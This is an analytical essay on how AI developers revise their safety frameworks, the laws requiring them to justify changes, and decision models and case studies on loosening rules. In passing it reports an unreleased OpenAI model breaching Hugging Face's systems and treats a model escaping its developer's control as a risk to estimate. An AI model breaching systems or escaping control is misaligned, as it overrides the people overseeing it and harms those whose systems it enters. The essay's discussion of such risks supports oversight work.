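Google DeepMind replaced its list of the evidence it would use to monitor released models, which included attempts at misuse, with the phrase "post-market monitoring". It had said it "will" update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, but now says they "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and for the first time allowed itself to consider how much a model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose.

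Stelling and colleagues complain that when a developer doesn't explain a change, outsiders can't tell whether it is a real weakening. A developer might simplify its public document while improving its internal practice, or drop a promise because it turned out to be badly designed. They do not conclude that either company became less careful.

They contrast these revisions with Anthropic's version 3.0, which they praise for its extensive public reasoning. According to Zhu's figures, Anthropic clearly announced only a third of the changes in that version, which complicates the comparison. Both assessments can be right, since Anthropic explained its main decision thoroughly but left readers to find most of the consequences themselves. Breyer's test is hard to apply when a commitment disappears without mention, because there is no explanation to compare with the original reasons.

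### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days" (*Business and Professions Code* section 22757.12). The law does not define a material modification (DLA Piper, 2025).

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers that sign it to include a changelog with any update to their safety framework, "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". They must also give the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them, unredacted access to the update within five business days of approving it. Signing is optional because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act,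 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The public may see much less than the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code, shows that signatories must publish only a summary of their framework and its updates, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

New York's RAISE Act copies California's duty almost word for word. *General Business Law Section 1421* requires developers to publish the modified framework and a justification within thirty days, starting January 1, 2027. New York State Senate bill *S. 8828* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first failure to publish a required document and $3 million for later ones. It also gives a new state office power to make rules, as a law firm notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

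| | California | EU code | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Material modifications | Any update | Material modifications |
| What the developer must provide | A justification | A changelog saying how and why | A justification |
| Who receives it | The public | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The public |
| Separate duty for weakening | No | No | No |

None of the three distinguishes weakening from strengthening in what a developer must explain. The EU code does favour protection in other ways. A signatory must keep its framework "at least state-of-the-art", so it can't weaken it below that level, however well it explains the change. It must also reassess the framework early if an accident or a more capable model suggests that its safeguards are no longer adequate. It doesn't have to do so if they prove needlessly expensive. But the code measures a framework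 against current best methods, so a developer could still weaken an unusually strong promise.

### How a justification can leave out the changes

A developer can give a reason for a revision without identifying each promise the revision affects. Suppose a factory raises its exposure limits for three solvents, lowers the limit for one, and tells workers that it has updated its limits to reflect current science. The reason may be good, but workers can't tell from it which solvents have become more dangerous to handle.

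Anthropic has published something close to this in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written with laws like California's in mind. In March 2026 it changed the danger levels for all four of its risk categories. In the changelog, Anthropic named the section and explained that the new levels better match its "evolving threat models and capability assessments", but didn't indicate whether they had become easier or harder to reach. By the time Zhu collected the document, Anthropic had removed the earlier versions from the site that hosts it, so readers couldn't compare the versions.

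California might require more than this if a court or regulator read "a justification for that modification" to mean a separate reason for every material edit. The wording allows that reading, but it fits a single explanation of the whole revision at least as well. The word "how" in the EU code more clearly suggests a description of the changes, but a developer can still describe them by theme, as Microsoft did when it wrote that it was adjusting its update cadence.

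Another part of the California law bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. This ban could apply to a company that described a serious weakening as an improvement. It would be harder to use against a company that never mentioned the change, and it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

A developer can change its framework first and explain the change up to thirty days later, whereas an agency must normally take comments before it repeals a rule. SB 53 also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation, as Stelling and colleagues note. A company that expects to break a promise therefore has a reason to remove it beforehand.

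There is no sign yet that California's SB 53 has made revisions clearer. In Zhu's sample, the strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five afterwards, but so few revisions by different companies can't show what effect the law had. xAI made 44 material changes in June 2026, including 24 weakenings, and Zhu found no published account of them. If SB 53 covers xAI and the company didn't publish a justification elsewhere, it is hard to see how it complied.

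### Zhu's proposal to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, so that readers can check the list against the text. For version 3.0, Anthropic would have had to publish 86 entries. In one, it might have reported removing its promise to maintain a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards, and labeled that change "weaker."

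This would take little work compared with revising a framework, and developers could still make any change they wanted. It treats loosening and tightening alike, so someone who accepts Scalia's view has no reason to object. It would only make the acknowledgement he required specific enough to use. But if developers keep changing their existing commitments as they have so far, most of the changes it exposed would be weakenings.

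The argument for listing, that a complete list leaves nothing out, is stronger than the evidence that it works. Developers that published more separate items tended to have lower silent rates, with a correlation of −0.58 across eight revisions, but the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the measure is items per material change. Developers might also write incomplete lists, because they would decide what counts as material and could describe a weakening as a clarification.

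Some changes are hard to label accurately as strengthening or weakening a commitment. Zhu found 54 that did both in different respects, much as Anthropic's new threshold for biological weapons does. A single label would mislead readers, so the developer should describe both effects. If the duty includes stating whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment, a redline doesn't automatically satisfy it, contrary to Zhu's suggestion. Anthropic marked all five changes in its redline for version 3.1, but for two of them it did not state the direction in any of its publications.

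A list of 86 entries could also make the three or four that matter hard to find. Readers would still need the developer to explain its most important decisions. California's justification requirement does this reasonably well, so a list should add to it, not replace it. New York's new office may be able to ask for both if its rulemaking power extends that far. The EU's AI Office already receives every signatory's updates and could compile lists itself.

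Outsiders can now do much of the work of finding changes themselves. Zhu's study shows that one researcher with a language model can compare twelve pairs of frameworks, and such comparisons will get easier. But they require both versions, and Zhu could not obtain three that were known to exist. A duty to keep old versions online would be easier to enforce than a duty to list changes, because nobody would have to decide which changes are material. The advantage of a developer's own list over an outsider's comparison is that a regulator can test it against California's ban on misleading statements, for example if it labels a weakened promise as unchanged.

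## Whether wrongly loosening a rule costs more than wrongly keeping it

When readers learn that a developer has weakened a commitment, they have to decide how good its reasons need to be. That depends partly on whether dropping a rule people need would do more harm than keeping an unnecessary one.

### A model with two kinds of error

Suppose an agency is unsure whether workers need a cap on their exposure to a solvent. Let p be the probability that they do. Let D be the loss if they need the cap and don't have it, and K the loss if the cap is in force and they don't need it. The expected loss without the cap is pD, and the expected loss with it is (1 − p)K. Having the cap is better when

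pD > (1 − p)K, which is the same as p > K ÷ (D + K).

If D is 9 and K is 1, the cut-off is 0.10. An agency should adopt a cap if there is more than a 10% chance that workers need it, and drop an existing cap only if it is more than 90% sure that they don't. Because the same decision rule requires more certainty to drop the cap than to adopt it, someone who agrees with *State Farm* that the standard is the same in both directions can still expect loosening to take more evidence.

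Changing a rule also has costs, because the agency has to run a rulemaking and factories have to rewrite their procedures. Suppose a change in either direction costs 0.5. The net benefit of having the cap is 9p − (1 − p), or 10p − 1. The agency should adopt the cap only if that benefit is above 0.5, which means p is above 0.15, and drop it only if the benefit is below −0.5, which means p is below 0.05. Between those values it should leave things as they are. If p is 0.12, an agency with a cap should keep it and an agency without one should not adopt it, even though they have the same evidence.

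| Losses | Cost of changing | Adopt if p is above | Drop if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 9, K = 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D = 9, K = 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| D = 1, K = 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| D = 1, K = 9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

If wrongly loosening a rule and wrongly keeping it do unequal harm, that affects whether loosening should be treated differently from tightening, because the difference moves the cut-off towards more protection or less. The disruption caused by a change is a reason to keep whatever is already in force, whether that is a rule or no rule. Since a first rule also disrupts existing arrangements, disruption justifies a higher bar for changing a rule than for making one only if more arrangements depend on the rule than depended on its absence.

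The last two rows reverse the losses. They might describe a rule that delays an effective vaccine because of a mild side effect. An agency should then adopt the rule only if it is at least 90% sure that people need it, and should drop it on fairly modest evidence that they don't. DeLong and Clark wanted this result for regulation in general. The model supports it only where a needless rule does more harm than a missing one, and supports a preference for protection only where a missing rule does more harm.

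Complying with a rule can also change the losses from wrongly keeping it. Once factories have bought ventilation, a needless cap costs them only electricity and upkeep. If that lowers K from 1 to 0.4, the cut-off for dropping the cap falls from 0.10 to about 0.04. So it can make sense to keep a safeguard that would no longer be worth building. Anthropic's decision to keep its existing safeguards but drop its commitment to stronger ones partly fits this pattern, though the dropped commitment concerned more dangerous models, for which D is probably larger.

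### Losses that nobody can undo

An agency can often put off a decision until it learns more, an option the simple model leaves out by treating each decision as final. Waiting is most valuable when one of the possible mistakes is permanent.

Suppose changes are free, p is 0.08, and a study due in a year will show whether workers need the cap. Suppose also that D and K build up evenly over ten years, so each year accounts for a tenth of the loss. If the agency can drop the cap now and restore it later without lasting damage, the expected loss from dropping it is 0.08 × 0.9, or 0.072. The expected loss from waiting for the study is 0.92 × 0.1, or 0.092, so dropping the cap now is slightly better.

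Suppose the liver damage is permanent, so that a single year of exposure would cause the whole loss of 9. Dropping the cap now has an expected loss of 0.72, nearly eight times the expected loss from waiting. The agency should drop the cap before seeing the study only if p is below about 1.1%, rather than 10%, because the mistake could be permanent.

This argument works only if better information is coming. An agency that keeps a rule until a study is finished, but never commissions one, may keep the rule indefinitely. Needless rules can also do permanent harm. A patient who avoids a useful drug because of a mistaken warning may die of the disease, and a factory that closes because of a cap may never reopen.

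Nobody can take back a stolen copy of an AI model's weights, but a developer can usually release a delayed product later. This favours keeping security commitments while the evidence is unclear. However, Anthropic argued that a careful developer that pauses may permanently lose its place among the leading developers. If wrongly loosening a rule and wrongly keeping it may both do permanent harm, the developer has to compare how large and how likely each harm is.

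### When the decision-maker gains and others lose

In the model so far, whoever decides counts everyone's losses. Suppose instead that a factory owner decides whether to keep the cap and counts only their own. The owner bears the full loss from a needless cap, which is 1 unit, but only 1 of the 9 units of harm from dropping a cap that workers needed, perhaps through sick pay. The workers bear the other 8. The owner's cut-off is therefore 0.50. Whenever p is between 0.10 and 0.50, the owner expects to lose less by dropping the cap, even though keeping it would lower the expected total loss.

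It would help to have someone other than the owner check the estimate of p, as the FDA does before a company removes a warning from a drug label. The cut-off can then stay at 0.10. Lowering it to 0.05 wouldn't solve the problem, because the owner would still estimate p and could choose the more favourable of two defensible studies and report 0.04, perhaps sincerely. It would also penalise an honest owner, who would have to keep the cap when p is 0.07 even though dropping it would be better for everyone.

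The argument applies to officials too. An agency that is blamed for every poisoning but pays for none of the ventilation has a reason to overestimate p, so outsiders should check its decisions to keep or add rules. Outside scrutiny is needed because of the gap between the person who decides and the people who bear the loss. For a developer revising its own safety framework, that gap is usually widest when it loosens a costly commitment.

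### After states repealed their helmet laws

Many US states have weakened or repealed laws that required every motorcyclist to wear a helmet, which has let researchers measure what followed. On July 1, 2000, Florida exempted adults who had at least $10,000 of medical insurance. *Florida's Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal and Fatality Rates* (Muller, 2004) used monthly deaths from 1994 to 2001 to estimate how many riders would have died without the change. Deaths in the following year were 48.6% above that estimate. The increase was 38.2% after controlling for trends in travel and 21.3% after controlling for motorcycle registrations.

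In *Increased fatalities after motorcycle helmet law repeal*, O'Keeffe, Dearwater and colleagues (2007) compared motorcycle deaths in Miami-Dade County, Florida, in the three and a half years before and after the repeal. Deaths rose from 72 to 125, and the share of dead riders who had worn helmets fell from 80% to 33%. But annual motorcycle registrations more than doubled, from 17,270 to 39,043, so deaths per 10,000 registered motorcycles rose only from 11.6 to 12.5, which was not statistically significant.

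The county study gives good reason not to attribute the whole rise in deaths to the repeal. However, 197 deaths are too few to rule out an increase as large as Muller found after controlling for registrations. Dividing by registrations could also hide part of the effect. If some people bought motorcycles because they no longer had to wear a helmet, both their deaths and their enjoyment of riding are consequences of the repeal.

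On April 13, 2012, Michigan stopped requiring helmets for motorcyclists aged 21 or over who had a motorcycle licence and extra insurance. *The Impact of Michigan's Partial Repeal of the Universal Motorcycle Helmet Law* (Carter, Buckley and colleagues, 2017) compared the twelve months before and after the change. Among 7,235 riders in police-recorded crashes, helmet use fell from about 93% to 71%, while the share who died hardly changed, from 3.3% to 3.2%. Among 1,094 riders admitted to trauma centres, the share with head injuries rose from 43.4% to 49.6%, and the share who needed brain surgery or similar treatment rose from 3.7% to 6.5%.

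The unchanged death rate doesn't show that the repeal was harmless. Carter and colleagues cite a review that found helmets reduce a rider's risk of dying in a crash by 42%. If that is right, the fall in helmet use should have raised the death rate from 3.3% to about 3.8%, and one year of crashes on each side of the repeal is too little data to detect such a rise reliably. The death rate among riders who still wore helmets also fell from 3.2% to 2.2%, so something besides helmet use had changed. Without a comparison state, the study couldn't show whether deaths would have fallen further under the old law.

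The American College of Surgeons' *Repeal of Universal Motorcycle Helmet Laws Linked to 26% Increase* (2026) describes a later study that compared Michigan with Wisconsin, Minnesota, Kansas and Colorado, using 19,685 crash patients from 2009 to 2015. After the repeal, the average cost of hospital treatment in Michigan rose by $5,785 per patient, or 26%. Motor insurance was not the main source of payment for about a third of the patients, so public programmes and hospitals often bore the cost.

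Helmet laws are a poor example of one group gaining while another bears the harm, because they mainly protect the people they restrict. Much of the loss from repeal falls on riders who chose to go without a helmet, although the hospital bills show that other people lose too.

### After states raised their speed limits

Speed limits are a better example because a fast driver can kill someone else. Congress imposed a national limit of 55 mph in 1974 to save fuel. It let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates in 1987 and repealed the national limit at the end of 1995.

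In *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*, Farmer (2019) analysed annual deaths per mile travelled in every state from 1993 to 2017, adjusting for unemployment, the share of young drivers, seatbelt use and the general trend. Each 5 mph increase in a state's maximum limit was associated with 8.5% more deaths per mile on interstates and freeways and 2.8% more on other roads. Farmer estimates that keeping the 1993 limits would have prevented 36,760 deaths over the period, or 3.8% of all traffic deaths.

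The estimate for interstates is more convincing than the total, because about 63% of the extra deaths come from other roads, where the effect was weaker and the state's maximum limit often doesn't apply. States that raised their limits may also have differed in ways Farmer couldn't measure, such as road improvements and safety campaigns. And Farmer worked for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which, like State Farm in the airbag case, has an interest in fewer crashes.

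By contrast, Lave and Elias found in 1994 that the overall risk of death fell by 3–5% after speed limits on interstates rose. They suggested that the higher limits let the police spend more time on dangerous roads elsewhere. Farmer cites a reply that rural interstates account for so few deaths that an increase there might not show up in figures for all roads.

van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, avoided many of the differences between states by comparing roads within California, Oregon and Washington. Some of their highways got higher limits in 1987 and 1996 while broadly similar ones kept the old limit. Raising the limit by 10 mph made traffic only 3–4 mph faster, but it led to 9–15% more accidents and 34–60% more fatal ones. Air pollution rose near the roads, and so did the rate of fetal deaths, by 9%.

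In Oregon before 1987, rural interstates had 0.82 fatal accidents per 100 million vehicle miles, while the comparison roads, which were main rural roads that kept the lower limit, had 3.76. The method therefore depends on the assumption that both kinds of road would have followed the same proportional trend if nobody had changed the limits.

Unlike the helmet studies, van Benthem's study also measured what people gained. The costs to society of raising the limit from 55 to 65 mph were two to seven times the benefits, which were mainly shorter journeys. Many individual drivers still benefited. They would gain from driving faster, counting only their own time, fuel and risk, if they valued preventing one death at $6.0 million or less. When everyone's losses are counted, the higher limit was worthwhile only if that value was at most $0.9 million to $2.0 million, well below the usual estimates.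 A legislature that listened only to drivers might therefore have raised the limit even if each driver judged the personal risk correctly.

None of this gives a general value for D or K. These studies show what happened after states loosened particular rules, and researchers are probably more likely to study repeals they expect to cause deaths. The studies provide little evidence of what it costs to keep unneeded rules.

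### After the US eased its blood-donor rules

American blood centres used to turn away any man who had had sex with another man since the early years of the AIDS epidemic. In 2016 they began accepting men who had not done so for twelve months, and later reduced the waiting period to three months. *HIV incidence in US first-time blood donors* (Belov, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two periods using data from 2015 to 2023.

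New HIV infections among first-time donors fell from 2.82 to 1.88 per 100,000 person-years, according to Saifee, Andrews and colleagues (2026) in *Current advances in 2025*. They also report that, in a wider analysis of about 60% of the country's blood supply, the estimated risk of a donation carrying an HIV infection too recent for tests to detect fell from 0.45 to 0.23 per million donations. The rules have since changed again, and *TTIMS Data Confirm No Increased Risk of Transfusion-Transmission of HIV* (2025), from AABB, the professional association for blood banks, reports that monitoring had still found no increase in risk.

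The figures rule out a large increase in overall risk after the shorter waiting period took effect, but they don't show that the change made blood safer. HIV may have become less common among donors for other reasons, and infections might have fallen further under the old rule. But the old rule had a real drawback, because it turned away healthy donors.

This change was safer than repealing a helmet law for two reasons. Blood centres still tested every donation, so the waiting period was one of several safeguards. Regulators and blood collectors had also set up a monitoring system in 2015, before the first change, and they relaxed the rule in steps, so they could have stopped after any step if infections had risen. They have since tightened another rule by asking blood centres to turn people away for two years after a dose of lenacapavir, a long-acting HIV prevention drug that can make an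 early infection harder to detect.

Researchers had also used models to estimate the danger of relaxing donor rules. The systematic review *Effect of donor exclusion criteria on blood safety and volume of donations* found that the risk rose in every plausible scenario, but only by 0.001 to 0.120 infected units per million donations. In the World Health Organization's European region, with about 17 million donations a year, that would mean at most about two more infected units annually. The models estimate the effect of the rule alone, while the American figures reflect everything that changed, so the two don't contradict each other.

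### Harms that have not happened yet

The most serious harms that AI safety frameworks address, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic, have not occurred. The studies of helmets and speed limits could detect the effects of rule changes because crashes are common. Thousands of Michigan riders were in crashes within two years, so even a modest rise in head injuries was visible.

We learn much less about rare disasters by waiting to see what happens. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rule is needed. If it is, dropping it leaves a 1% chance of disaster each year, and if it isn't, the chance is 0.1%. The probability of five years without a disaster is then 95% if the rule is needed and 99.5% if it isn't, so five such years would lower the probability that the rule was needed only from 10% to 9.6%. A developer's clean record after loosening a safeguard is therefore weak evidence that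 the safeguard was unnecessary.

Once researchers knew how much a helmet reduces the risk of death in a crash, they could roughly predict the effect of repealing a helmet law before any state tried it. Developers can similarly test a safeguard before loosening it, for example by measuring how often skilled testers get past it. But such a test doesn't show how many people would attempt an attack or how many would succeed.

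The blood-donor case suggests another. The monitoring system counted infections among donors, most of which testing would catch, instead of waiting for patients to fall ill. The nearest equivalents in AI are incidents that do limited damage, such as the breach of Hugging Face's systems by an unreleased OpenAI model. A developer that wants to loosen a commitment could decide in advance which such incidents to count and how many would make it restore the old commitment. This works only if such incidents come before the disaster and the developer can still restore the safeguard when it sees them.

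The models of blood donation were useful because researchers knew roughly how common HIV was and how soon after infection tests could detect it. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI model escaping its developer's control. Estimates of p and D for such events rest largely on judgment, which makes it more important that they don't come only from the company that would save money by loosening the rule.

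### The reversal test

If estimates rest on judgment, people may favour an existing rule just because they are used to it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) call such a preference status quo bias if it is irrational. They describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with reliable service chose what they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58% chose the less reliable service they already had, and fewer than 6% chose what the first group had.

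The philosophers Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for this bias. If someone thinks that moving a quantity in one direction would make things worse, the test is to ask whether moving it in the other direction would too. If they think so, they should explain why the present value is the best one nearby. Very few possible values are better than all those around them, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

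Two people might oppose raising the solvent cap from 10 parts per million to 20. The first would gladly lower it to 5. She passes the test, because she wants more protection and isn't attached to the number 10. The second opposes 5 as well. He can't rely on the claim that too little protection is much worse than too much, because that claim would also support trying a cap of 5 on fairly weak evidence. Anyone who demands strong proof both for adding a protection and for removing one needs a different argument.

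He might say that the agency chose 10 after studying the alternatives. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar answer for evolved traits, such as the size of the heart relative to the body, but only if conditions have changed little and evolution selected for what people now value. An agency that compared caps of 5, 10 and 20 can give this answer until the evidence or the industry changes. An AI developer that chose its thresholds in 2023, with little experience of the models they would apply to, has a weaker case that they are right.

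He might also point to the cost of changing. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system, which few people doubt is better, though the United States may still be right not to adopt it. This is the switching cost in the model, and it can justify opposing a change from 10 to either 5 or 20 without claiming that 10 is ideal. But it is easy to exaggerate, because people pay it once while the benefits of a better rule continue. In the model, a switching cost of 0.5 is half the lifetime cost of a needless cap. Retraining inspectors is unlikely to cost that much, but refitting every factory might.

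Bostrom and Ord designed a second version of the test to account for transition costs. Suppose a new additive makes the solvent twice as harmful, and the agency lowers the cap from 10 to 5 to keep workers as safe as before. Years later, factories stop using the additive. If going back to 10 would be a mistake, then under the second test, that is evidence that a cap of 5 would have been better even without the additive.

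The inference is weaker for the solvent than for their own example, an intelligence-raising treatment they assume is safe and affordable. By the time the additive disappears, the factories have paid for the ventilation that a cap of 5 requires, so keeping that cap costs them little. Without the additive, they would have had to buy the ventilation to move from 10 to 5. The test can therefore show that the agency should keep the stricter cap once the factories have the equipment, but not that the equipment was worth buying.

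## Whether rules that are hard to loosen discourage their adoption

An agency can compare the two kinds of error to decide whether to keep an existing rule, but this comparison leaves out how the difficulty of loosening a rule affects the decision to adopt it. An agency that expects a rule to be hard to drop may adopt a weaker or vaguer one, or none. If enough agencies do this, strict scrutiny of loosening could leave people less protected.

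The federal ban on weakening appliance standards creates this incentive. An official choosing between minimum ratings of 12 and 13 for air conditioners knows that a successor can raise the minimum but can't lower it. If the official is unsure, 12 is the safer choice, even if 13 is a little more likely to be right. Rule makers can also keep their flexibility by using vague wording. If a company promises only "safeguards appropriate to the risk," it would be hard to accuse it of weakening that promise later.

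### A developer's decision to make a promise

Suppose an AI developer is considering promising a safeguard for its future models. Let q be the chance that the promise turns out to be bad, meaning that it costs a lot and protects nobody. Otherwise, the promise is sound and protects the public.

If people were certain that the developer would keep a sound promise, their trust would be worth 4 units to it, after the cost of the safeguard. If they think it will keep a sound promise with probability k, their trust is worth 4k. If the promise is bad, the developer loses 10 units when it can't get out, which happens with probability s. It therefore makes the promise only if

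4k > 10qs.

A sound promise that the developer keeps gives the public 10 units of protection. The expected protection is 10(1 − q)k if the developer makes the promise, and zero if it doesn't.

| How the developer can loosen | k | s | Protection if q = 0.2 | Protection if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | 0.4 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Only under strict scrutiny | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 0 (no promise) |
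| After an accurate review | 0.85 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 4.25 |

When q is 0.2, the developer gains 3.6 units of trust for an expected loss of 1.6, so it still makes the promise under strict scrutiny, and the protection more than doubles. When q is 0.5, the expected loss rises to 4.0 and the developer promises nothing. The developer stops making the promise once q exceeds 0.45, because the expected loss is then greater than the gain in trust.

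The developer could also make a weaker promise. Suppose this promise gives half the protection, earns half the trust and causes a loss of 4 units if it turns out to be bad. Under strict scrutiny with q at 0.5, the developer gains 1.8 units and expects to lose 1.6, so it makes the weaker promise. The public gets 2.25 units of protection, slightly more than it would get from the strong promise that the developer could easily drop, so a weaker promise does not always leave the public worse off.

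Across many developers, strict scrutiny raises the share of sound promises that survive from 40% to 90%. If the promises it discourages are of average value, it increases total protection as long as developers still make more than about 44% of the promises they would otherwise have made. But the missing promises may be more valuable than average, because developers are most likely to hold back where they are least sure. Those are often promises about much more powerful models, which could matter most.

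These numbers are invented, but they separate two effects that people tend to treat as one. The public gains when a developer keeps sound promises, and the developer hesitates to make promises because it fears being stuck with bad ones. A reviewer who can tell sound promises from bad ones does well at both values of q.

### Karnofsky's case against firm early commitments

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. In 2023 he had worked with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of such policies and pitch it to companies. He always saw Anthropic's first policy as a draft to improve on. He writes that if he had thought later changes would look dishonourable in themselves, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design.

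He mainly argues that a company rarely knows enough to make a firm promise about a fast-changing technology. A good commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later, but he thinks the old policy had begun to make it harder to do the right thing. In his view, Anthropic could have met its strictest requirements in time only by pausing or slowing down drastically, potentially for years. Staff could either gamble on approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements didn't apply soon.

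He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell below the thresholds, though he doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. He worries that the policy shifted security work away from dull but useful basics and towards a few measures against the theft of model weights, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems.

Karnofsky thinks the policy worked where the target was ambitious but achievable. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than it otherwise would have, because many departments had to cooperate on a goal the company had publicly declared. He compares this to a runner who goes faster when aiming for a personal record than when aiming for a world record.

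In version 3.0, Anthropic promised less outside review than its adviser Karnofsky wanted, partly because it feared regretting the promise. He wanted outside reviews of the company's risk reports as soon as possible, but Anthropic committed to them only for much more capable models. He explains that a reviewer with access to secrets could criticise the company unfairly, that Anthropic would have little recourse, and that it might not find a suitable reviewer in time. He concedes that the capability threshold would ideally have been lower.

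The opposing argument is that people rely on a promise mainly for when it becomes hard to keep. An employee who joins a company because it has promised to pause gets little from that promise if the company can withdraw it once a pause looks likely. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company dropped a promise because it was bad or because it was hard to keep, so even a withdrawal for good reasons can make people doubt the next promise.

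Karnofsky replies that most of the old policy's force came from a public goal that leaders supported. He argues that embarrassment, annoyed bosses and poor performance reviews can still push staff to meet a goal, even without the threat of a halt to training. He admits this is an open question.

His testimony shows that making rules hard to loosen does discourage their adoption, but not that this would have reduced protection much. In a more modest policy, he would presumably have left out the commitments that Anthropic later withdrew. He would probably have kept the safeguards against help with weapons, which were achievable. Employees would also have had a more accurate idea of what the company was prepared to do. One of his original hopes was to influence other companies and lawmakers, and a less ambitious policy might have done so less. But he doesn't think any government has come close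 to requiring the ambitious measures.

Karnofsky, too, wants some friction in loosening rules, though less than the year or so it took to produce version 3.0. He writes that "it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons". His critics could accept that aim, but they disagree with him about whether a company can judge for itself which policies are good.

### Whether review stops agencies from making rules

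Agencies faced demanding review long before AI developers had safety frameworks. Many lawyers believe this review has made rulemaking so slow and costly that agencies avoid it, a problem they call ossification. Pierce, in *Two Problems in Administrative Law*, wrote in 1988 that an important rule could take up to a decade. The agency then faced the D.C. Circuit, which was upholding fewer than 30% of the agency actions it reviewed, compared with 74% in the other circuits. He expected agencies to stop making policy or to disguise it as rulings in individual disputes. Seidenfeld (1997), in *Demystifying Deossification*, describes how agencies also avoid rulemaking by issuing policy statements that aren't legally binding. Companies often obey these statements to avoid trouble, although the public has had no right to comment on them.

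The car-safety agency that lost the *State Farm* case is a leading example. According to a case study by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, the agency lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over a recall, and it moved away from setting standards towards recalling defective cars. Yackee and Yackee (2012) cited the study in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* but doubted that such stories describe ordinary rulemaking.

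Researchers collected 2,792 proposed rules and 2,718 final ones issued from 1950 to 1990 by the Department of the Interior, whose work ranges from endangered species to mining. They compared the years before and after the start of 1976, around when critics believed ossification had set in.

| | Proposals up to 1975 | Proposals from 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Became final rules | About 89% | About 88% |
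| Of those, final within 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Of those, final within a year | About 90% | About 65% |

The department's rules took longer, but the number of rules per year rose by more than half, and the department abandoned hardly any more of its proposals. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, examined all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and reached a similar conclusion. It also found signs that procedural constraints speed rules up, although the effect may fade or reverse for proposals that have been pending for a long time.

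New duties explain much of the growth at Interior. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, and the output of the Fish and Wildlife Service, which decides which species to protect, rose by over 170%. Growth of this kind could hide a good deal of deterrence. More importantly, the researchers could count only the rules that the department proposed. They acknowledge that an agency expecting trouble may never propose a controversial rule.

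Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, raised three objections to the study:

- Most of the work comes before the proposal. Another study, of ninety Environmental Protection Agency rules, had found an average of about four years before the proposal and one and a half years after it.
- Ossification affects only high-stakes rules, of which the whole government issues about a hundred a year. The Interior data mix such rules with routine ones.
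- Courts were already making rulemaking difficult before 1976, and the Supreme Court removed some of the burdens in 1973 and 1978. A comparison of the two periods therefore can't isolate the effect of review.

The second objection is the most serious, because the rules people fight over loosening are usually high-stakes. But Pierce concedes that nobody has studied such rules systematically, so his case rests mostly on individual examples. One is a board that Congress created in 1852 to prevent steamboat explosions. Without any court review, the board cut explosions by 80% within five years, whereas the car-safety agency took almost twenty years to deal with a single well-known hazard. Too much else had changed between the 1850s and the 1970s for this comparison to prove much. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) argues that case studies can't separate the effect of review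 from other causes, such as disagreement inside the agency. It also cites a study of 150 environmental rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took.

Pierce also called the difference in delay "relatively small", which understates his case, because the share of rules finished within 200 days fell by half.

Both sides studied the burden of making rules, not of loosening them. An agency may avoid rulemaking because each rule takes years of work, without fearing that it will be unable to loosen the rule later. Stricter scrutiny of loosening alone would make adoption no harder, so it would deter only agencies that think ahead to a possible repeal. A better test would compare similar agencies with and without an anti-backsliding law, to see whether those with one choose weaker standards.

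### What an agency gains when its rules are hard to change

Nielson (2018) argues in *Sticky Regulations* that ossification, which makes rules slow and difficult to change, has an overlooked benefit. An agency often needs private companies to make investments that take years to pay off, and companies hesitate if the next administration may reverse the rule. Ossification makes it more believable to them that the rule will last.

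A factory owner subject to a solvent cap might have to choose between good ventilation, which is expensive but lasts twenty years, and masks, which are cheap but work less well. If the next president could lift the cap within months, the owner might buy masks and wait. Ventilation is a safer investment if repeal would take years, and workers then get better protection from the same rule.

Nielson argues in *Optimal Ossification* (2018) that delay also gives the public time to respond to the most significant rules, and that people can lose confidence in law that changes too quickly. He doesn't claim that every procedure does more good than harm.

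His argument corresponds to a high k in the model, because people trust a promise when its maker can't easily withdraw it. Like Pierce's argument for stability, it applies to weak rules as well as strict ones, since a company that builds a plant under a weak standard wants that standard to last. It supports extra scrutiny of loosening only where investors or the public need assurance that protection will continue.

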